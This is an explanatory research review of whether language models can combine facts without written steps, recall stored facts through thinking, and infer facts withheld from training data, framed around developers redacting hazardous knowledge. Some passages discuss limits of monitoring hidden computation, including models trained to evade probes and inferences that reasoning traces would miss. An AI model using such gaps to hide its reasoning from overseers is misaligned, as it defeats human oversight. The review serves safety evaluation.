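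To test the second step, the researchers pushed the model's internal state further towards Stevie Wonder. In 60% of cases, this brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when the prompt named him. Both tests succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The success rate varied widely by question type and was above 80% for up to 23% of the types.

The first step became clearly more common as the model grew from 7 to 70 billion weights, while the second hardly changed. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might reflect a fundamental limitation of current designs or pretraining, but newer models have not borne this out. Such a limitation would have greatly helped withholding, because larger models would have kept failing to use the facts they had retrieved.

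These prompts did not rule out shortcuts, because many documents mention both "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder's family. In 2025 Yang's group published a stricter test that left out questions whose starting point and answer appeared together in large collections of training text, and questions a model could answer by guessing. On this test, the best models combined known facts in about 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in about 5% when it was a year.

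The contrast fits the experiments in which a model could use a fact as a second step only after practice. Text about a place or a person often uses facts about a country without naming the country, but probably does this much less often with facts about a particular year. A single average for "two-hop reasoning" is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can make a particular connection.

### Chains that no document would contain

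Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-hop questions comes from tests that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt published in January 2026. The questions use numbers to connect unrelated facts. Each starts with a fact that is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which a composer died. That number then identifies an element, a US state by the order in which it joined the Union, or the winner of a prize in a given year. Longer questions also ask for the state's flower or motto, or the winner's date of birth.

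For each length, the table gives an example and the share of questions that each of three models answered correctly. The models had to answer immediately.

| Facts in the chain | Example | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Who won the chemistry Nobel in the year 1900 plus technetium's atomic number? | 60% | 31% | 9.7% |
| 3 | If Pushkin died at age N, what is the flower of the Nth state to join the Union? | 34% | 7% | 3.9% |
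| 4 | The literature laureate of 1900 plus magnesium's atomic number was born on which day of the month, and which element has that number? | near chance | near chance | near chance |

Hardly any document would discuss both Pushkin's death and state flowers, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer to such a question. To keep models from scoring well by guessing, Greenblatt made sure each type of question had many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases that work almost as names. For example, "the 17th US president" is used so often to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model hardly needs a separate step to identify him.

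Missing knowledge explains little of the failure in the best models. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the individual steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Yet it did worse than the older Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately. Greenblatt doesn't report the same check for GPT-4, and some of its errors may come from facts it didn't know.

Gemini's scores are also uncertain because Google provides no way to turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt instead wrote the start of each answer himself, showed the model 20 worked examples, and marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. Gemini could still have reasoned without the service reporting it. He estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that this greatly inflated the scores. Hidden reasoning should also have helped Gemini do well on chains of four facts, but it did not do well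 on them.

These models seem to stop at three facts largely because they have difficulty recalling one fact after another from the weights, rather than because of their number of layers. When Greenblatt put lists of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question with two or three steps and more than 75% of those with four. However, that task is also easier because the model only has to match text.

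Allen-Zhu, whose 8-billion-parameter models barely managed two steps, expects that a model trained at a large enough scale to learn two steps would still fail at three. Opus 4's scores look much like this, but Gemini 3 Pro had already progressed beyond two steps.

### Why meaningless tokens help

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 in the table depend on filler tokens, which add no information. Greenblatt added a count from 1 to 300 after each question. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 46% on questions that combine two facts and from 34% to 18% on those that combine three. Opus 4's score fell from 31% to 17% on two facts and from 7% to 5% on three. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as counting.

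A language model does the same amount of arithmetic at every position in its input, whether the token there is a name or a dot. At each layer, the computation at one position can also use the previous layer's results from earlier positions. Three hundred extra tokens therefore give the model 300 more positions where it can look up facts and store intermediate results before it produces the first word of the answer.

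The filler adds no layers, however. Later positions can use a result only in a higher layer than the one where it appears, so they cannot use a result that first appears in the last layer unless the model writes it down.

One reader proposed the simpler explanation that filler might only cue the model to take the problem seriously. Greenblatt tested this on competition mathematics, where filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, and found that changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference.

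Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task included questions such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. Accuracy on adding two recalled facts rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect if the models use filler for computation, because those positions can't access the later question.

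With filler present, the final position attended less to the question and more to the dots, which in turn attended to the question. When DeepSeek added the atomic numbers of two elements, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing. In those cases it had recalled both facts but failed to combine them, so the compositionality gap was visible in its internal activations.

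To check that the model uses what is stored at the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal states there from one question to another that involved adding the same number to a different fact. The answer to the question the states came from then rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer.

They also tried to identify the hidden steps without already knowing them. They collected the 50 top-ranked words from the states at the dots and had another language model guess what the first one had been working on. On correctly answered questions, its top two guesses included the right intermediate values 82% to 94% of the time. Every intermediate value was a number or a name, and nothing in the setup encouraged either model to hide it. It is an open question whether the method would work on vaguer ideas or on a model trained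 to evade it.

A company that hosts a model could monitor in this way whether it combines facts without written steps, at least in simple cases. But any user can add filler by typing 300 numbers after a question, so a developer who wants to know whether a model can reach a withheld fact should also test it with filler and repeated questions. A test without them could miss nearly half of what the model can do, as it would have with Gemini on chains of three facts.

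### A prediction from 2023

In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without chain of thought. He set up two questions on Manifold, a prediction market, about whether a model could do specific examples by 2026. The easier example was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. The harder example was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

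Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved the easier of two problems in all 128 attempts. On the harder problem, Gemini succeeded 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4.5 failed every time.

Both problems had been public for three years, so solving them would prove little. Greenblatt also generated many similar problems. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89.0% on sums of two facts, but they scored 7.3% and 36.0% when they had to turn the sum into the name of an element.

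Greenblatt concludes that Gao was wrong and that both markets should resolve to yes, although he suspects that the rules were not meant to allow worked examples in the prompt. He is clearly right about sums, but they are the easier case because a model can look up both numbers at the same time, as the small models in Wang's experiments did when comparing two people's ages. The harder problem needs another lookup after the sum, and at the start of 2026 one model could sometimes do it.

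### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, went well beyond this. Rohan Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 problems, many of which he had just made up, and ran each at least 20 times. The API reported no reasoning tokens on any run.

In one problem, the model has to identify the longest river in Einstein's birthplace, the last national capital downstream, and the inventor that capital's airport is named after. It then has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani also tried shorter versions, each supplying one more intermediate result.

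| Question starts from | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. These figures come from repeated runs on a few informal problems, so they are better evidence of what Astra can sometimes do than of how often it would succeed on a new chain.

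Nobody outside OpenAI has established why Astra is so much better. It may run its input through the same layers more than once, which would let it use the early layers again to retrieve another fact. Small models with this design were able to combine facts that others could not. Subramani favours this explanation, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, treats reports of Astra's architecture as rumours. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, which he does not consider an explanation.

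Broader tests found a similar jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time when it must answer without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5, this was about 3 minutes. The figure had been doubling roughly once a year, a trend that would take it to about 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with much wider uncertainty because the model came close to the limit of what the tests can measure.

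Time horizons are a poor guide to chaining facts. Subramani notes that a person who knew the facts could solve, in under two minutes, the chains that Astra gets wrong. The old yearly trend is also not a safe basis for deciding how long an implied fact will stay out of reach, because one model passed the 2028 forecast about two years early.

### Familiar facts and rare ones

As with withheld facts, no training document is likely to state the answers to Greenblatt's and Subramani's questions, but the best models still answered them correctly. However, each step started from a subject that many texts discuss, such as a state, a prize or a large river. The premises of a withheld fact may be much more obscure.

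Familiarity seems to matter even among well-known facts. When Greenblatt kept only two-hop questions about facts he considered more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively suggests that Gemini's score fell because Gemini is unusually accurate on obscure facts about prize winners, which the easier set left out.

In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, GPT-4o combined about half of the familiar pairs of facts that it knew. But in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the revised *Two-Hop Curse*, it scored at chance when combining separately learned facts about people like Russ and Hay. Model size can't explain the difference, since both results come from GPT-4o. The brief fine-tuning might, as might the inclusion of plain arithmetic as one of the four familiar tasks.

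Karmim and colleagues argue that scale won't help with facts a model has never seen in combination, because a larger model trained on the same text still lacks the examples. Their models did not improve with size, but the largest had only 774 million weights, fewer than the smallest Llama in Khandelwal and Pavlick's comparison. Much of the progress on familiar facts came at far larger sizes. They also cite the persistence of the compositionality gap in GPT-3, but this is weaker support now that newer models have narrowed the gap.

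Models may also fail to learn rare facts in the first place. Greenblatt left out the birth dates of Miss America winners because many of these women aren't famous enough for models to have memorised the dates reliably. If the only document about Nora Feld's birth mentions the Aldous Observatory once, a model may never learn the connection, and then it can't work out her birthplace, however well it combines facts. Larger models tend to retain more of their training data, so this protection could weaken as models grow, even if combining rare facts got no easier.

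If the model does learn where Feld was born and the observatory is famous, her case resembles the questions that Gemini 3 Pro and Astra can answer, and a developer should expect a frontier model to say "Trieste" at least some of the time. If the observatory is obscure, the only direct evidence comes from small models and from facts added by fine-tuning. Testing a frontier model on facts that appeared only a few times in its pretraining text would be more informative, but neither Greenblatt nor Subramani measured how often their facts appeared there.

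## What written reasoning recovers from a model's weights

The models in those tests had to answer at once, but in ordinary use a model can write at length before answering. This helps it combine facts and, less obviously, recall single facts that it has stored but cannot produce when asked directly.

### What each written step adds

To answer the question about Nora Feld, a model can first write that she was born in the city where the Aldous Observatory stands. On the next forward pass, it can look up the observatory's location as if someone had asked for it by name. Writing out the first step avoids both suspected causes of two-hop failures, the order of the layers and the form of the bridge entity, and the model needs no training in using the location as a second step.

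In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove how the number of steps a transformer writes limits what it can compute. The table gives the results for an input of n tokens, including an earlier result for transformers that write no intermediate steps.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, which covers computations that finish in a fixed number of parallel stages |
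| About log n | At most L, which covers computations that need very little memory |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof uses each written token to record one step of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer. One example, which resembles following a chain of facts, is deciding whether a list of one-way links leads from one point to another. A transformer that answers immediately cannot solve this for lists of every length, but one that first writes about n² tokens can. The positive results assume idealised attention and a slight change to the standard design. The negative results assume that certain classes of problem differ, as most computer scientists believe.

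These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit and contain every link, so they can't explain why GPT-4o failed to combine two facts about Russ and Hay. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an explanation, because its theorems are about facts stored in the model. The setting has N entities and R relations. Each relation links every entity to one other, and each question chains k relations.

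A transformer with k layers can answer such questions directly if every layer has room for a lookup table of all N × R facts. Otherwise, it can store the answer to every possible chain in the vector that represents the starting entity, but the size of that vector then grows with Rᵏ log N. If the model writes down each intermediate entity, a single layer is enough for a chain of any length, and the size of the vector grows only with R log N + k. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a model answering directly needs either a lot of storage across its layers or a large vector. Their proofs don't show whether training would find weights that work in these ways.

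Writing out recalled facts can help a model even when a question requires only one step beyond recall. Allen-Zhu and Li ranked 100 university subjects arbitrarily and asked models which of two invented people had studied the higher-ranked one. The models could name almost everyone's subject. After training on questions about 25,000 people, they scored 52.2% when they answered directly, barely above guessing, and 96.4% when they wrote down both subjects first. Including examples with the subjects written out in the training barely improved direct answers.

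### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that writing out reasoning also helps with questions that need only one fact and no further step, which none of the above explains. They built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. One fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The article names the band before the bassist, so a question that asks for the bassist is direct and one that asks for the band is reverse.

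Calderon and colleagues wrote ten questions about each fact and put them to 13 models, eight times each, with thinking and without. Another model graded the roughly 4.5 million responses. The score of a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses. Two definitions build on this score:

- A model has *encoded* a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the article's text up to the answer. In one task it continues the text, and in the other it answers a question placed at the end. It may not think first.
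- A model *knows* a fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four short questions that come without the article. Two of them are direct and two are reverse, each in a different wording.

The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of the short ones.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Thinking reduced these failures to 11% or 12%. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly.

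Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, since a fact needs one success in two tests to count as encoded but four in four to count as known. The definitions can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded. Seeing a hundred words of the article may also help a model guess a fact it never stored, although the researchers tried to choose facts that the text doesn't give away.

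Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. The table covers only facts the model had encoded. "Rare" and "popular" facts come from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Model and facts | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | about 95% |
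| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | about 93% |

Thinking therefore added 19 points on GPT-5's reverse questions and 12 on its direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them.

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. So an obscure premise is more likely to be in a large model's weights than its answers to direct questions suggest, at least if the premise is in Wikipedia. Larger models improved mostly by storing more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion, while the share encoded but not recalled grew.

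In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and easier for nine. But a model can check each option using only the direct link, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments with invented celebrities. The result therefore doesn't show that the models know the link in both directions and have trouble only with recall, as Calderon and colleagues conclude.

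WikiProfile also doesn't test reversal cleanly, because Wikipedia's order isn't the only one in the training data. A profile of Paterson elsewhere may well name him before the band. Some of the 74% that GPT-5 recalled in reverse without thinking probably comes from such documents.

### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made models trained to do it more consistently correct. This rules out the explanation that thinking helps those models simply by making their answers more varied, so that one of eight attempts is more likely to be right. Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt asked them to, became less consistent. Prompting a model to reason may therefore recover much less than training it to.

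In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with thinking switched on and off. They used two sets of 1,000 questions, mostly about single facts, and sampled 100 answers to each question. Thinking raised the share of questions that the models answered correctly at least once. This advantage often grew with the number of attempts, so thinking produced answers that the models rarely or never reached without it. It helped no more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones.

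Some of the gain came from extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Normal thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler accounted for most of the gain on a first attempt. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit did not come merely from switching the model into its thinking mode. Over many attempts, filler of any length fell short of normal thinking, and beyond about 2,000 tokens it began to hurt performance on one of the sets.

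The content of the model's reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. This helped considerably more than filler of the same length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. It correctly named Birendra when the prompt included its own list of the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when filler replaced the list. The researchers call this effect factual priming. Their control is incomplete because they removed only statements that tied the answer to the question, so the right name could still appear elsewhere in the list.

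The facts a model recalls can also be false. On the two sets of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% and 71.1% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was true, but only 26.4% and 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, which explains part of this difference, but some of it remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. A model that works out Feld's birthplace in writing may likewise get it wrong if it names the wrong observatory.

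### Training a model to recall more

Developers mostly teach models to think through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, rewarding correct final answers. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found signs that this training leaves recall underdeveloped. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by an average of 0.8 points across four models that already reasoned by default, but mostly did not help with mathematics.

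They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. Its score on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On questions that people had typed into Google, it rose from 30.7% to 34.9%, although the training had not included any. The model's reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and the researchers saw no improvement in its quality. Often the trained model named the right answer sooner. A developer who reads a model's reasoning to find out how it reached a withheld fact may therefore learn little.

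Reinforcement learning can also improve recall in models that write no reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion weights by rewarding correct direct answers, then tested them on facts that the training questions had not covered. Llama 3.1 improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on the Google questions, and across three sets of questions the models improved by an average of about 27% relative to their starting scores. This gain was well above that from asking the models to reason step by step without the training.

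The training seems to have made stored answers easier to produce rather than added new ones, because the untrained models could find most of the same answers when given 256 attempts. But the trained models answered 6% to 13% of the Google questions for which the right answer had never appeared in 128 earlier attempts. So a developer who asks a model for a withheld fact 128 times without getting it has not shown that the fact is missing from the weights.

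### Searching backwards through a list

Written reasoning also lets a model answer a reverse question using only the direction it learned. Suppose a model can name Bobby Paterson as the bassist of Love and Money but can't answer when asked which band he formed with three members of Friends Again. It can list Scottish bands from the 1980s, recall the bassist of each and stop when it reaches Paterson. Gekhman and colleagues found that models' reasoning often lists candidate answers.

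If the list has N candidates and the right one is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the average number of checks is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2.

For 20 bands, that is 10.5 checks. At 15 tokens per check, the model writes about 160 tokens, which is very little for a model that thinks at length.

The search fails if the right band isn't on the list or the model can't recall its bassist. It can also stop too early, at a band that the model wrongly credits to Paterson. If this happens with probability f for each wrong candidate, the chance of reaching the right one without a false match is

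(1 − (1 − f)ᴺ) / (N f).

With f = 0.01, this is 91% for 20 candidates but only 0.1% for 100,000.

Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies are a case of the second kind. Finding one of 100,000 people from a birth date would take about 50,000 checks on average, or 750,000 tokens at the same rate, but these models could read only 512 tokens at a time. They would also have to come up with the names to check. A category like "Scottish bands of the 1980s" brings names to mind, but an invented person's birth date or employer gives no clue to the name.

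Showing a model how to reason backwards does not supply the missing name either. In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024), models that had learned facts in one direction received prompts with worked examples of the reasoning needed to reverse such facts, but a large gap between the two directions remained.

A user who has a list can get around this. With a directory of all 100,000 people, a simple program could ask the model for each person's birth date in a separate short prompt, at little expense. The main obstacle would then be false matches. If 1% of people matched falsely, the search would return about 1,000 wrong names along with the right one. That would still reduce the uncertainty from log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, to about 10 bits.

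An index can make the list unnecessary. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because many texts print verse numbers both before and after the verses, so the model has learned to go from verse to number and back. They suggest that developers add line numbers to important documents for this purpose. Catalogue numbers in technical documents might unintentionally have the same effect.

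### What thinking can do for a fact that nobody wrote down

The facts in these recall studies come from Wikipedia, other reference sources and collections of quiz questions, so somebody had stated each of them in writing. The results show that thinking makes it easier for a model to recall stated facts, including in reverse. They don't show that a model can infer a fact that no document states.

The nearest thing to such a case in WikiProfile is a fact that a model had not encoded but could answer correctly with thinking. In the strongest models, at most 5% of the facts were not encoded, and thinking recovered no more than 20% of those, which is at most 1% of the total, or about 20 facts. Calderon and colleagues note that the model might have guessed these answers or inferred them from other facts, or that the encoding tasks might have missed stored facts.

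A model's written steps come from the same weights as its direct answers, so by the data processing inequality they can't add information about a withheld fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts that can't be derived from other facts, such as the years in which institutions were founded. Across 100 open models, accuracy rose with size, but newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of similar size. This suggests that improvements in reasoning don't make up for facts that a model never stored. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that thinking helped Qwen3 models recover some answers but also led them to replace some correct answers with wrong ones.

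When other documents imply a withheld fact, thinking matters because it helps the model recall the premises. Suppose the two sentences about Feld and the observatory are as hard to recall as the rare Wikipedia facts that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded, and that recalling one doesn't affect the chance of recalling the other. The model's chance of recalling both then rises from 40% (0.633²) without thinking to 70% (0.834²) with it. The model would still have to combine them. The best evidence that it could do so in writing is the experiment with Russ and Hay, where no training document stated the answers.

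## Models that infer a hidden fact from scattered training examples

The reversal and two-hop experiments mostly tested what a model could work out when asked, but a model may also infer a fact during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could recover a hazardous fact from hints, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, after a developer had redacted every statement of it from the training data. Their results are the main evidence against the claim that implied facts stay out of reach.

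### The five tasks

Each task has a hidden value z, which the researchers call a latent. One procedure, φ_T, generates training documents that depend on z, and another, φ_E, generates the test questions:

d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z),  Q ~ φ_E(z).

No single document reveals z. The questions differ in form from the documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned z and can connect it with what it learned in pretraining. The prompt contains no training documents, and the model writes no intermediate steps. Treutlein and colleagues call this ability "inductive out-of-context reasoning" because the model must draw one conclusion from many observations.

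| Task | Hidden information | Example from training | Example test question | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? | 5,045 per city |
| Coins | Coin KLS lands heads 70% of the time | One flip of KLS came up heads | Is its chance of heads 70% or 80%? | 1,500 per coin |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | What does f compute? | About 2,500 per function |
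| Mixture of functions | Every output is either x − 1 or 3x | Input 76, output 75 | Which functions were possible? | 6,000 in all |
| Parity | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is X2? | 32,000 in all |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all five tasks and GPT-4 on all but the functions.

### City 50337

For the city task, the researchers gave codes to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training data compared each coded city with 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, giving the distance and the compass direction in five wordings each. A few comparisons among the coded cities brought the total to 5,045 statements per code. They added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance so that the model could not simply match it to a figure from pretraining, then rounded the result to the nearest 100 kilometres.

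Someone with a globe could locate the city to within a few hundred kilometres from three of these distances. The first places it on a circle, the second usually narrows that to two points, and the third determines which point is right. With all 500 distances, the errors largely cancel, and an ideal reader could locate the city to within roughly 10 kilometres. The information bound therefore doesn't rule out inferring the city from the data.

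After one pass through the data, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over the five cities and ten training runs. A model that had learned which five cities were involved, but not which code stood for which city, would have scored 20%. GPT-3.5 could also pick Paris from a list of French cities. When asked to choose a typical food from five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%. The training data never mentioned food, so the model had combined the hidden city with what it already knew about the country.

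The task was easier than a realistic case in two ways. Every prompt, in training and testing, began with a statement that a company gives real cities coded IDs, so the model didn't have to infer that there was a city to identify. The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 settled on Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

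A model may therefore fail to infer a withheld fact, even after training on thousands of consistent hints, if a better-known alternative fits them almost as well. It then gives the wrong answer instead of none. *Generalization or Hallucination?*, which tested five language models, argues that correct and false inferences of this kind come from a single process, in which a model associates concepts whether or not they are causally linked.

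### Partial success on the other tasks

The coin task shows how weak the individual hints can be. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, and each training document contained only one. Asked to choose between the two figures, every model preferred 80%. But models trained on an 80% coin preferred it more strongly, and researchers could use the strength of that preference to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had learned the difference, but a user who only read their answers would not have noticed.

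On the function task, GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition of most of the simple functions, including x + 883 in a separate test with large constants. It did worse on functions like 3x + 2, which combine two operations. Some failures had no obvious cause. For example, it defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but never defined x + 5 correctly, answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. When it had to apply one hidden function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%, even though the training data included examples of this with other functions.

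In the parity task, GPT-3.5 gave the right values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The mixture task was the hardest, and it is the only one that does not attach the hidden information to a name, such as City 50337 or KLS. GPT-3.5 identified the right pair of functions more often than the baseline, but its accuracy was low.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks it was trained on. In the coin, mixture and parity tasks, it answered the test questions more accurately even though it was no better at predicting new examples of the training data, so a better fit to the data does not explain its lead there. Treutlein and colleagues caution that OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently. Both models are now several generations old, and two models are weak evidence of a trend. In 2024 the researchers thought it unlikely that models of the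 time could infer hidden facts this way in cases that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning.

### Training succeeds where the prompt fails

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been trained on them. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and no better than the baselines on cities, coins and parity. Fine-tuning had the advantage of using thousands of documents, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 barely helped. With the city documents in its prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than fine-tuning. Writing out their reasoning would probably have helped both models, but the researchers did not allow it.

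In the reversal experiments, by contrast, models did better with the fact in the prompt. If GPT-3.5 could not work out the city from 200 statements in its prompt, it is unlikely to have done so in one forward pass by recalling statements from its weights. It probably made the inference during training. Methods that read a model's written steps, or its internal states while it answers, would then miss the inference, because the model would only be recalling that City 50337 is Paris.

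In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for what training had changed in the model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights, on the city and function tasks using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. An adapter on a single layer added nearly the same vector to the model's internal state regardless of the text. The researchers then replaced the adapter with a single trained vector, added wherever the code name appeared, and it worked at least as well as the adapter.

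Their explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of, for example, Tokyo, which it uses to answer questions about the city's country or food, and training only has to make the code name activate it. But the trained vector looked quite different from the one they got by subtracting the model's state for the code name from its state for the real thing, and new training runs produced different vectors again. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the analysis to two other tasks, one of which trains a model to write insecure code.

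On this account, training can attach a new name to something the model can already represent, which is much less than discovering something new. Earlier training on the parts can be enough. For example, the model had probably seen few examples of the exact function x + 883, but it could already add and handle large numbers.

### Why Paris and not Daphne Barrington

One hypothesis is that a model learns an implied fact during training if the fact helps it predict the training text. The total benefit of knowing a hidden value z would be

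G(z) = Σᵢ [log p(dᵢ | z) − log p(dᵢ)],

where p(dᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the prediction targets in document dᵢ, and p(dᵢ | z) is the probability it would give them if it knew z.

For the cities, G is very large. A model that knows nothing about City 50337 has about 180 possible answers for its distance from Sydney, the multiples of 100 between 2,000 and 20,000 kilometres. If it treats them as equally likely, its loss is log₂ 180, or 7.5 bits. A model that treats the city as Paris is uncertain only about the random error, so it has four or five possible answers and a loss of about 2 bits. Its loss is more than 5 bits lower on each of some 2,500 distance statements, or over 12,000 bits lower in all. Identifying one of the world's 10,000 largest cities takes only log₂ 10,000, or 13 bits.

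Learning a reversed fact does not help a model predict its training text, because a link from the film to Daphne Barrington does not help predict a sentence that names her first. A link from Russ to the city of Showing also does not help the model predict Russ's spouse, or the spouse's birthplace, when the two facts are in separate documents.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that a model learns what its current task needs and often fails to store the rest in a usable form, because nothing in training directly pushes it to do so. In one experiment, they trained small models on 4,096 ciphers. The models saw the full definition of each cipher and practised using it, but for some ciphers the exercises left out certain symbols. The models could recite the definitions and could encipher the missing symbols when the definition was in the prompt, but they scored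 close to zero when it wasn't.

The result was the same for reversals, even when the training data contained 20,000 facts and the reverse of all but 200 of them. The principle also seems to hold outside language. Agents that had learned to find certain objects in a maze were much worse at finding others that they had often passed on the way.

When Lampinen and colleagues put the relevant training document in the prompt, models solved both the ciphers and the reversals, provided their training had included practice using information from earlier in the same document. A model that can search its own filtered training data might therefore infer facts that the data implies but training did not teach it.

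### Testing the explanation

Several results fit the hypothesis. The small models that recovered deleted ages had seen dozens of comparisons involving each age, and knowing the age would have helped predict all of them. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* taught models relations such as a < b and b < c, then tested them on a < c. The models mostly did better than chance, though not consistently. The hypothesis would explain this if the models learned to place the symbols on a scale, which would help them predict the comparisons they trained on and also let them infer ones they never saw.

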